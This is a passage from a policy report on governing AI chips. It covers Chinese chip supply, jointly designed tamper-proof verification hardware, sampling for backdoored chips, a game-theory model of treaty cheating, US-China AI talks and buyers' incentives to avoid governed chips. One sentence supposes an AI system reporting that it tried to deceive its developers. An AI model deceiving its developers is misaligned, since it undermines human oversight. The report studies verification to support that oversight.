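| Largest of 2026 (informal) | 550,000 | 840,000 | 48% |
| Largest of 2028 (informal projection) | 8.4 million | 12.8 million | 730% |

If poorer software cut utilisation to 20 per cent, every number in the table would double, and the largest run of 2026 would take nearly all of Huawei's output that year. In practice, much of that output is 950PRs, which Huawei designed for running models, and the rest goes to several competing companies. The Chinese government could direct more of the output to a single developer.

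By 2028, there could be too few Chinese-made chips to train a frontier model on them alone. Even if Huawei made 1 million H100e in each of 2027 and 2028, the Chinese-made chips in Zakaria's count and all of Huawei's output since that count would total less than 4 million H100e. The informal projection implies 6.4 million for one training run. A fixed limit is much easier to exceed. About 64,000 Ascend 950DTs, a fifth of the number Huawei probably made in 2026, could reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 90 days.

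## What would bring China and other rival states to govern their own chips?

A state that makes its own AI chips can leave out any feature another state demands. American law can require Nvidia to add a governance mechanism, but Huawei answers to Beijing, so its chips will have one only if China agrees, willingly or under pressure. Public accounts of the 2026 talks between the American and Chinese governments do not mention such mechanisms.

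Chinese-made chips supplied less than 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity by the end of 2025, so leaving them out would reduce coverage only slightly at first. The greater harm would be to the rules everywhere else. Barnett argues that a state which slows its own AI development alone risks falling behind its rivals, so restraint will last only if each side can check on the other.

### Designs that both sides could trust

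An American mechanism might contain a backdoor (a hidden way for someone else to get in), which gives China an obvious reason to refuse it. The Chinese government has already questioned Nvidia about suspected backdoors, and the US government would be at least as wary of a Chinese design. Aarne and Petrie describe several ways around this problem for FlexHEG, whose two main parts are a tamper-resistant enclosure and a guarantee processor that checks the AI chip's work.

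Governments could have experts from every side examine an existing security design. This might be the quickest route, but commercial designers work in a hurry and seldom plan for an attacker with a state's resources. Open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra avoid some of these problems, but reviewers can still miss a deliberate flaw. Aarne and Petrie point to speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards.

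Engineers from both sides could instead design the mechanism together from scratch and justify each choice to one another. Anyone trying to plant a flaw would then have to explain why an odd choice was better than the alternatives. Joint design may matter most for the enclosure, because physical tamper protection is less mature than cryptography and harder to prove correct.

If the United States and China can't work together, each could make its own parts. Every chip could carry one American and one Chinese guarantee processor, built to the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the chip would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in the American processor would be useless unless the Chinese one had it too. The same could work for enclosures, with one side's fitted inside the other's. Aarne and Petrie think the industry could bear an increase in overhead from, say,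 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost. For a $37,000 B200, the overhead would rise from $1,850 to $3,700.

Each side could also make the enclosures for the other's chips, since each wants an enclosure that its rival can't open. This would not suit the guarantee processor, because a flaw hidden in its licensing function might let one side switch off the other's chips.

Control of the firmware raises a similar fear. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme for chips that enforce rules, all the approving states must sign each firmware update, which expires after perhaps three months. If they disagree about new rules, a smaller number of them can extend the current ones. This compromise is difficult with only two approving states. If one signature were enough for an extension, either state could agree to stricter rules and secretly keep the old ones running in its own data centres. Requiring both signatures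 would let either state lock everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

All of these designs remain proposals. Ansari cites an assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms.

### Overseeing production

A trusted design is no use if the factory makes something else. Aarne and Petrie propose that an international body, the main member states or both oversee production at every stage:

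1. **Fabrication:** Factory machines accept only the approved design unless a representative of the international body authorises a change. Cameras run continuously, and someone from each major bloc is always on site.
2. **Testing:** An organisation other than the manufacturer tests every guarantee processor. Chance decides which testing site each one goes to.
3. **Transport:** Parts travel in packaging that shows any sign of tampering.
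4. **Sampling:** Inspectors pick perhaps 1 in 1,000 finished devices at random. They feed them unexpected inputs, check that they disable themselves when someone tampers with them, and compare detailed images of the circuits with the design.
5. **Delivery:** Each customer receives a random selection of devices, so someone who slipped a bad batch through could not count on buying it.

If inspectors sample a fraction p of all devices, and n devices are compromised, the chance of picking at least one of them is:

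chance of catching the batch = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

For 1,000 compromised chips and a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 63 per cent. The chance depends heavily on how many compromised chips the attacker needs:

| Compromised chips | Sampling 1 in 1,000 | Sampling 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 99% | over 99.9% |

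Training a model the size of Grok 4 would take so many compromised chips that inspectors would almost certainly sample some. But stealing the weights of a powerful model might take only one compromised device, which sampling would almost always miss. The formula also holds only if inspectors recognise every compromised chip they sample. If they recognised only half, their chance of catching the batch of 1,000 would fall from 63 to 39 per cent.

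Sampling cannot detect chips from an undeclared production line. Aarne and Petrie would therefore register chip factories and some of the machines inside them, and send inspectors at random to check that the machines are at their registered locations. Barnett considers new production much easier to track than chips already sold, because so few companies are involved.

A state could still leave the agreement openly and go back to making chips without the mechanism. The new chips would take time to accumulate, which would give other states a chance to react. Aarne and Petrie suggest that members could even divide the supply chain among themselves so that none could make advanced chips alone, but China is trying to become able to do exactly that.

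### When would an agreement hold?

Critics of AI treaties argue that the temptation to cheat would be too great. Aarne and Petrie test this with a simple game between two major powers, each of which can comply with the agreement or secretly break it. Once one side detects cheating, it abandons the agreement too, and both race to build the most powerful AI. The model has four parts:

- **Compliance by both sides** is worth 1 to each of them.
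- **Winning the race** is worth W, measured against the value of compliance.
- **The chance of catastrophe**, d, is the probability that the race ends in a disaster for both, such as a great-power war or loss of control over AI. A disaster is worth 0, and so is losing the race.
- **The cheater's chance**, p, is the probability that the side which cheats first wins the race, provided there is no catastrophe.

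Complying is better than cheating when:

W × (1 − d) × p < 1

Suppose complying is worth 1 to a state, winning is worth 1.5, and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent. If cheating first gives a 60 per cent chance of winning, cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.81, so a rational state complies. If the chance of winning is 80 per cent, cheating is worth 1.08, so the state cheats. The two choices are worth the same when the chance of winning is about 74 per cent.

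| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe | Agreement holds if the cheater's chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

Detection matters because it limits the cheater's head start. If the other side notices immediately, the cheater's chance of winning stays near 50 per cent, which is still too high for the agreement in the last row to hold. Suppose a cheater has a 50 per cent chance of winning if the other side notices early and a 90 per cent chance if it doesn't. With a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the agreement would hold only if early detection were at least 40 per cent likely when winning is worth 1.5, and at least 86 per cent likely when it is worth 2.

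When the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 − 1/W, cheating never pays, even for a state sure to win the race. That limit is 33 per cent if winning is worth 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie give it as 1/W, which does not follow from their own inequality.)

Much depends on the value of winning, and the figure of 1.5 is a judgement. Aarne and Petrie say it would be between 2 and 10 if states valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size. For the chance of catastrophe, they start from a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise this to 10 per cent because an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous. However, the beliefs that matter in the game are those of leaders in Washington and Beijing, whom the survey did not cover.

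The model also treats losing to a rival as no better than extinction, which makes cheating look less attractive than it is. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the break-even chance in the first example would fall from 74 to 68 per cent. The model leaves out smaller disputes, such as a refused inspection, and the difficulty of restoring trust after someone finds a secret data centre.

Getting both sides to join could be harder than keeping them in. A state with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race would gain from joining only if it believed the chance of catastrophe was above about 17 per cent, again assuming winning is worth 1.5. The United States has far more AI computing power than China, so it may be harder to persuade.

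The weaker side could offer concessions in return, but the two sides would probably want different promises. Aarne and Petrie expect the state that is behind to ask for terms that preserve the balance of power, such as a cap on training compute, shared access to the best models, or a veto over the other side's largest training runs. The leader would prefer to promise only that its AI won't threaten its rival's security, for example by undermining the rival's nuclear deterrent, because that would let it keep its lead.

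Aarne and Petrie think an agreement in which chips only report their use would probably be more stable than one in which chips enforce the rules. If one side evaded the enforcement, the other side's own chips would still limit what it could do. Under a reporting agreement, the honest side could respond as soon as it discovered the cheating.

### Measures that need no feature on the rival's chip

Some measures don't depend on what is inside the chip, so they would also cover legacy chips, and governments could use them while engineers were still developing a shared mechanism.

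| Measure | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | Chips of any make or age at declared sites | Hidden sites and those closed to inspectors |
| Monitoring power and heat | Large sites, including undeclared ones | Small clusters; what the chips are doing |
| Limiting chipmaking equipment | The number and quality of new chips | Existing chips; how anyone uses them |
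| Switching chips off | All computing at the inspected site | Hidden sites |

Barnett's proposed regime would gather all AI clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres. Inspectors could count Huawei's chips as easily as Nvidia's, but they would also need to know what the chips were doing. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. The software can reach that accuracy when the cloud provider cooperates, but researchers have not systematically tested it against an owner who disguises the work.

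Infrared images can reveal the heat from an undeclared data centre. But Ansari notes that one cannot tell AI training from, say, climate modelling by power use alone, and that no published study shows how often such monitoring raises false alarms.

Limits on chipmaking equipment do not need China's consent, because foreign companies make the most advanced machines. These limits already hold back Huawei's output, but they do not restrict what China does with the chips it has, and they may make it less dependent on foreign suppliers in the long run. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus in China that further curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. The two governments could also agree to cap the total computing power in each country's data centres. Aarne and Petrie think this would require good tracking of the chip supply chain but no special hardware.

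Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states could switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. This would be simple to check, but it would end the useful work those chips do for businesses and the public.

Data-centre inspection is the closest substitute for a hardware mechanism because it covers old and new chips from every maker, but it requires China's consent just as much.

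### Would either side open its military sites?

Barnett warns that states may refuse to let a rival's inspectors into military data centres. Even a state without secret clusters would have to show that its bases contained none. If the agreement exempted military sites, a government could move forbidden work there.

Aarne and Petrie answer that governed chips could reduce how much outsiders need to see. A military data centre could stay cut off from outside networks and release only short signed statements, for example that no training run had exceeded an agreed size. Inspectors would not learn what the military was computing, but they would still need some access. Aarne and Petrie accept that an owner with unrestricted access to a chip might defeat the first tamper protections, so somebody would have to inspect a random selection of the chips.

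Observing a closed site's power supply from outside could limit how much computing it might hide. A cluster of 160,000 H100s would draw about 270 megawatts, and the same capacity would need at least 330 megawatts at the computing per megawatt of Huawei's Horinger campus. An agreement could therefore exempt military sites whose power supply was too small for a frontier training run. This safeguard would be weaker against a state that was willing to train more slowly or that used many small sites together.

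States have accepted imperfect verification before. Aarne and Petrie note that national intelligence agencies have identified undeclared military nuclear facilities for the International Atomic Energy Agency to investigate, and Ansari argues that AI hardware governance should likewise aim to make cheating detectable, not impossible. The stability model supports this approach if the gains from winning are modest. If leaders believe that AI will decide which country dominates the world, they might not accept even a small chance of an undetected military project.

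### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

China has tended to complain about American chip restrictions in AI talks. It did so at a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, according to 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*. Two years later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue on AI. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). That could also keep location checks out of the AI talks, since Washington wants the checks mainly to enforce its export rules.

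In September 2026, after the US and Chinese leaders met in Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting serious incidents. China's foreign ministry confirmed both, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out.

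US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to share best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on AI safety, but this remains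 unconfirmed.

None of these statements explains how either side would check the other's promises. In the relationship, chips have mainly been something to withhold. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington announced its licence rule for AI chips bound for five countries, to stop Chinese companies from using them in data centres there. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that Beijing threatened countermeasures, and that neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese summary of the meeting mentioned AI chips.

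Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the US-China relationship can support. He says the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes him and Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who says each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share.

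The incident channel could nevertheless give both sides a reason to want verification. If one government reported that an AI system had tried to deceive its developers, the other might suspect a trick to slow it down. Aarne and Petrie suggest that verifiable records from the data centre could make the warning believable. This would require governed chips only where developers train and test their most powerful models, a much smaller request than putting a mechanism in every chip China makes.

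### States that make few chips

About 18 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to countries other than the United States and China. That is 3.6 million out of 20 million H100 equivalents, enough for 22 training runs the size of Grok 4. Most of these countries make few or no advanced chips, so their suppliers can set conditions.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States could import the most advanced AI chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. Members would first give each chip a unique identity and record it in a registry, then track changes of ownership and carry out random audits, and later add hardware features. Belfield argues that suppliers have more leverage over AI than over nuclear technology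 because many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of nuclear equipment under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Smaller states may resent rules that the largest powers write. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving them a collective vote on updates to the chips' rules, so that joining would bring some influence as well as access to hardware.

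Refusing to sell chips to a country has no effect on the chips it already has, and it works only while there is no other seller. Asia Times reports that in July 2026 China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. Huawei cannot yet meet demand at home, so it has few chips to offer these countries. If its production catches up, a country that rejects American conditions could buy Chinese chips instead, unless China has agreed to impose the same conditions.

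Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a few states that stay outside an agreement. But those states could make the agreement unworkable if they gathered enough untracked hardware. A single host with 5 per cent of the 3.6 million H100e would have 180,000, more than a training run the size of Grok 4's would need.

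## Do governance features drive buyers to ungoverned hardware?

There is little evidence so far that governance features alone have driven many buyers to ungoverned AI chips. Chinese regulators cited the danger of tracking and remote shutdown when they turned against Nvidia in 2025. But they had already been steering companies towards domestic chips, and American export controls had blocked Nvidia from selling its best products in China.

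### Four ways to avoid a governed chip

A buyer who dislikes a governance feature can choose a rival's chip, buy before the rule takes effect, keep old chips longer or pay more for used ones. These choices affect the amount of ungoverned compute differently.

Buying from a rival adds to ungoverned compute only if the rival makes more chips as a result. Huawei can't meet existing demand, so at first new customers mostly push up its prices. Tom's Hardware reports a price rise of about 20 per cent for the Ascend 950PR in 2026. Over several years, though, the extra revenue could help pay for new factories.

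Buying chips before a rule starts turns chips that would have been governed into legacy chips. Suppose the world has 20 million H100e when the rule starts, and buyers would normally add another 30 million over the following year. If they bring a tenth of those purchases forward, the legacy stock becomes 23 million, and coverage after a year is 54 per cent instead of 60. The extra 3 million H100e would be enough for about 19 training runs the size of Grok 4.

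Chinese firms similarly stockpiled foreign memory before the United States announced export controls on it in December 2024. AI chips are harder to stockpile while factories are sold out, because one buyer's early order displaces another's. They also lose value in storage. If a chip sells for half its original price after two years, a $37,000 B200 loses about $11,000 in the first year, so storing it for that year makes sense only if the buyer expects governance to cost more than that. This storage loss doesn't apply to a buyer who can use the chip immediately.

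Keeping old chips longer slows the decline of the legacy stock. Higher resale prices discourage owners from scrapping chips and move used chips towards the people most eager to avoid the rules, but they create no new computing power.

### When switching pays

Suppose ungoverned compute costs k times as much as governed compute for the same amount of useful work. That cost should include electricity and the effort of adapting software. If a governed chip costs P and its governance feature costs the buyer another G, the governed option costs P + G and the ungoverned one costs k × P. The buyer stays with the governed chip as long as:

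G ≤ (k − 1) × P

G includes the money and trouble of complying, and also distrust: the buyer's fear that someone could use the feature to spy on the chip or switch it off. For a $37,000 B200, the condition gives these limits:

| k | Governance cost at which the buyer switches |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | $3,700 |
| 1.5 | $18,500 |
| 2 | $37,000 |
| 3 | $74,000 |

Direct costs alone would rarely reach the $18,500 limit for k = 1.5. By the earlier estimate, location checks would cost at most $12.50 a chip each year, and a 10 per cent overhead for FlexHEG would cost $3,700. Distrust of the shutdown feature could add much more. If a shutdown would cost the buyer the $37,000 chip and $100,000 in lost business, a perceived shutdown risk of about 13.5 per cent (18,500 ÷ 137,000) would be enough to make the buyer switch.

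A shortage of substitutes raises k. Suppose a governance feature makes buyers want to replace a million governed chips at k = 1.5, but sellers have only 200,000 ungoverned substitutes and can't supply more in the short run. Sellers can raise the price until most of the buyers give up. If that happens at k = 2.5, only buyers who put the cost of governance above $55,500 a chip will switch.

Biden administration officials calculated that losing access to Nvidia's H20 would make running advanced models three to six times more expensive for Chinese companies, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025), which gives one estimate of k for China. At the lower figure, governance would have to cost twice the price of the chip before a Chinese company saved money by switching to ungoverned hardware. Chinese chips have improved since, so k has probably fallen. It also varies with the workload. For small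 jobs on gaming cards, k may be below 1, so buyers would choose the ungoverned card even if governance cost nothing.

The condition also assumes that the buyer is free to choose. In China, the government has made much of the decision.

### How China turned against Nvidia's chips

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025, shortly after Washington allowed H20 sales to resume. It demanded that Nvidia explain what it called "backdoor safety risks" in the chip, according to Fortune (2025). Xinhua's official account, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), mentions US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions on exported chips.

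In its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator also claimed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. The statement included no technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and no way for anyone to access or control them remotely.

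Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors, and suggested domestic ones for sensitive posts. A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, but Geopolitechs points to the 2023 case of the American memory maker Micron. The CAC opened a security review of Micron in March and failed the company in May. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop using its products, and other Chinese companies became wary of them.

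Within weeks, authorities sent companies notices that discouraged use of the H20 but did not ban it, most strongly for work connected with government or national security, as Advisor Perspectives reports. In some notices, they asked companies why they had bought the H20 instead of a local chip and whether they had found security problems in it. The CAC then told large technology firms to stop new H20 orders until it had finished a security review, and the state planning agency asked companies not to buy any Nvidia chips, according to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*.

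In September 2025 the CAC also told companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders for it. Nvidia had designed this workstation chip to stay within US export limits. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025).

The next dispute was over imports of the more powerful H200. In January 2026 the United States began to consider export licences for it case by case. Beijing required its own approval, and in July it prepared to allow limited purchases. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said Beijing wanted to ease a temporary bottleneck in training while China continued to pursue self-sufficiency. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, followed in August. The United States was understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of these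 had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's import approval, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia then said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China but gave no reason (Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*).

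Domestic suppliers gained from this. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, and Tom's Hardware lists Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent among the companies placing orders. But the same three companies also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards, with a total list price of over $35 billion, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. That is almost three times Huawei's expected revenue from AI processors. Nvidia told partners they might get only 5 to 10 per cent of what they had asked for, and companies that expect a shortage may ask for more than they need. Even so, companies that thought Nvidia's hardware was too dangerous to use would not have placed these orders.

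### Were governance features the cause?

Beijing's preference for domestic chips predates the dispute over tracking. Chinese officials were urging companies to choose local chips over Nvidia's H20 in September 2024, eight months before the Chip Security Act reached Congress. They had also introduced energy-efficiency standards that the H20 did not meet. Advisor Perspectives reports that the pressure also affected AMD's AI chips, although the CAC's accusation named only Nvidia.

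Other policies in 2025 pointed the same way. An August order required publicly owned data-centre companies to get at least half of their chips from Chinese producers, according to CRN Asia's *Does Beijing's Nvidia ban signal a new phase in US-China tech standoff?*. Engadget relays a report that regulators had concluded Chinese chips now matched or surpassed the weakened models Nvidia could sell in China. The order against the RTX Pro 6000D also came days after Beijing found that Nvidia had broken Chinese antitrust law (Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges*).

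Even the campaign against the H20 has a competing explanation. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said on television that America wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. Engadget, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Chinese officials found his remarks insulting and looked for ways to restrict purchases in response.

Beijing's later decisions also fit industrial policy better than fear of backdoors. Beijing planned to let companies buy some H200s for training, where Chinese chips were weakest, while asking them to prefer Chinese chips for running models. A backdoor would be at least as dangerous in a cluster training China's best models as in one running models. The strict guidance on government work fits a real security concern most closely.

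American export bans explain much of the rest. They kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, so Chinese companies would have needed other suppliers even if nobody had proposed a location check.

Governance features probably strengthened the case of Chinese officials who wanted to restrict Nvidia, and may have mattered most for sensitive users, but they are unlikely to explain most of the move to domestic suppliers. Still, the Cyberspace Administration of China acted while location verification was only a proposal in Washington, so a feature can cause distrust before it is built. A law that required tracking would make that distrust easier to justify.

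Better evidence would come from comparing buyers who face the same trade rules but different governance features. For example, Nvidia decided on 30 November 2026 to require foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence. If their orders fell compared with those of other cloud companies in the same country, the requirement would be a likely cause. The comparison would be cleaner in countries not covered by the new American licence rules, which began in Malaysia and Singapore 11 days before Nvidia's decision.

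If buyers in China fear tracking, chips that support it should sell there at a discount to similar chips that don't. Nvidia planned to introduce location verification on Blackwell chips first, according to TRT World, but reported prices show no sign of a discount on them. By October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier, while servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million (CNA). If the Blackwell servers also hold eight chips, buyers are paying over three times the H200 price for two to three times the computing speed. However, Blackwell's other advantages could mask a discount, and buyers of smuggled chips may expect to keep them offline, where the feature could not report their location.

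### Serial numbers, escrowed keys and satellites

Disputes over features in other kinds of hardware also show how much depends on the alternatives.

In January 1999 Intel announced that its Pentium III processor would carry a serial number that software could read. Privacy groups called for a boycott, fearing that websites would use the number to track people. Within days Intel promised to supply software that kept the number switched off by default, and it later left the feature out of the Pentium 4. Buyers had a ready substitute in AMD's processors, so k was close to 1. But the companies' annual reports show no obvious shift away from Intel. Its revenue rose about 12 per cent in 1999, from $26.3 billion to $29.4 billion, and AMD's rose about 12 per cent too.

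These totals include other products and can't show what Intel would have sold without the serial number. AMD also launched its successful Athlon processor that August, so even a clear shift to AMD could have been due to the Athlon rather than the serial number. The episode shows that public opposition can make a company withdraw a feature, but it provides no evidence that many buyers left.

The Clipper chip did much worse. The White House proposed it in April 1993 as a way to encrypt telephone calls while keeping them open to investigators. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves. AT&T built the chip into a telephone security device, but the government was the main customer, and officials had abandoned the scheme by 1996. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) showed that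 users could block the government's access while still using the encryption.

Anyone who wanted encryption could use other products, including PGP, a free program released in 1991. With k at or below 1, even slight distrust put buyers off. The feature's main purpose was also to give the government access, so making that access optional would have defeated the Clipper scheme. An AI location check that owners could switch off would have the same problem.

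Satellites are the best-known example of a product marketed as free from American rules. In March 1999 the United States moved commercial communications satellites onto its list of controlled weapons. A foreign satellite with even one controlled American part then needed American permission for export. The French manufacturer Alcatel Space responded with "ITAR-free" satellites, which were meant to avoid the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). China launched one of them, Chinasat 6B, in 2007.

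US manufacturers' share of world satellite revenue fell from about 60 per cent in the late 1990s to about 40 per cent in the mid-2000s, according to the Satellite Industry Association, an American trade group. The industry blamed the export rules. But demand also slumped after the telecommunications boom, European manufacturers had become stronger competitors, and a few large orders could change the shares considerably from year to year. The fall therefore doesn't show how many buyers were avoiding the rules.

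ITAR-free satellites also appealed to buyers who wanted to launch on Chinese rockets, because American rules effectively barred satellites with controlled parts from using them. Escaping a ban like this is a stronger motive than dislike of paperwork. Avoiding every American part also proved difficult. Alcatel's successor, Thales Alenia Space, gave up the ITAR-free label in 2013 after finding that components sold to it as uncontrolled were subject to the rules.

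AI chip buyers are in a weaker position than the buyers in any of these cases, because leading chips have few good substitutes and, unlike software, can't be downloaded for free. The satellite case suggests that if good substitutes appeared, a foreign supplier could advertise that its chips were free of American controls.

### The Gruenspecht effect

Strict rules for new products can also keep old ones in use. *Differentiated Regulation*, a 1982 paper by Howard Gruenspecht, described this effect for car emission standards. Tighter standards make new cars more expensive, so demand for used cars increases and their value rises. Owners then repair cars they would otherwise have scrapped. Because old cars pollute more, tighter standards can raise total emissions for a while.

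*Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy* (Jacobsen and van Benthem, 2015) uses American records of used-car registrations and values to measure how scrapping responds to prices. It finds an elasticity of about −0.7, so a 10 per cent rise in a used car's value reduces scrapping by about 7 per cent. In a model of fuel-economy standards that uses this figure, people keep old cars longer, which eliminates 13 to 16 per cent of the expected fuel savings.

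No comparable measurement exists for AI chips, but the car figure shows the possible scale. Suppose owners would normally scrap 1 million H100e in a year, 5 per cent of a legacy stock of 20 million, and a governance rule raises used prices by 10 per cent. With the same elasticity as for cars, owners would scrap 930,000 instead. The extra 70,000 H100e left in the stock would be less than half of what a training run the size of Grok 4's needs, though the number would grow if the effect continued every year.

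Governance features on new chips would do little to make owners keep older, ungoverned chips longer, as long as those owners had no economic reason to scrap them anyway. Keeping an H100 running is usually cheaper than replacing it at present, so most H100s will stay in use until they fail, with or without a rule. The features would also have little effect where electricity is scarce, because new chips get more computing power from the same supply, and that gain would outweigh a small governance cost.

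Buyers' incentive to choose ungoverned hardware would grow if chip improvement slowed, because old chips would then compete better with new ones, or if the governance mechanism made new chips noticeably slower or less trusted. Rapid growth in the total stock of chips would hide this effect in coverage figures, but it would still be visible in residual compute.

### Why buyers might accept the features

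Some customers may want the same technology for their own reasons. Nvidia's location check relies on confidential computing, security functions that protect data while the chip is processing it. Nvidia presented the software as a way for data-centre operators to monitor the health and inventory of their chips, and in 2025 it planned to make installation optional, according to TRT World. An operator with thousands of GPUs can use such a tool to find faulty or missing ones. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) notes that the tool is free.

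By the end of November 2026 the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. This shows that some customers are willing to use it, although 100,000 is less than 2 per cent of the chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026 alone. Some customers may not have joined freely, since cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

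Access to chips gives buyers a stronger reason to accept governance. If a neocloud that refuses the feature has to buy on the grey market at 1.5 times the normal price, then under the switching condition it would accept a governance cost of up to half the normal price. A location check costs far less. But a neocloud whose tenants distrust the feature also has to count the rent it would lose if they left.

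Chinese companies have accepted conditions to get American chips. The American rules for the H200 require buyers to screen their own customers and require independent laboratories to test the chips before export. They also limit exports to China to half the number sold to American customers for domestic use. The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. The conditions that Financial Express lists do not include a location check, so these sales don't show that Chinese buyers would accept one.

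A mechanism that every Chinese company was willing to accept could still fail if Beijing blocked the imports. The H200s in Hong Kong had American permission, and Chinese technology companies wanted more computing power, but Beijing withheld approval for large imports.

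## How have earlier controls treated equipment already in use?

Lawmakers have usually either exempted old equipment from a new rule or set a date for its replacement. The old stock mostly disappeared in only two of five earlier cases, in which governments set end dates for single-hull oil tankers and for mobile phones that could not report their location. Those dates left time for most of the old equipment to reach the end of its normal life. AI chips are similarly short-lived and most belong to a few companies, but they are easier to hide than a tanker or a phone in use.

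### Four kinds of grandfathering rule

Grandfathering means exempting equipment that existed before a rule from some or all of that rule. Four approaches appear in the cases below:

- An open exemption allows owners to keep, use and sell old items, and nobody records who has them.
- A registered exemption allows this only for items on a list that accepts no new entries.
- A retirement schedule sets a date by which each old item must go out of use, depending on its age or type.
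- A fleet target requires a company to bring a set share of its equipment, old and new, up to the new standard.

In the case of nuclear material, governments never agreed on whether the old stock should be exempt at all.

### Fissile material

In 1993 the UN General Assembly called for a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that can fuel a nuclear bomb. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus, asked the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon to find terms on which talks could start.

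*Report of Ambassador Gerald E. Shannon of Canada on Consultations* (Shannon, 1995) presented an agreed mandate to negotiate a "non-discriminatory, multilateral and internationally and effectively verifiable" ban on producing fissile material for nuclear weapons. Some delegations thought the mandate covered only future production, and others thought it covered past production too. The compromise let any delegation raise the question once talks began.

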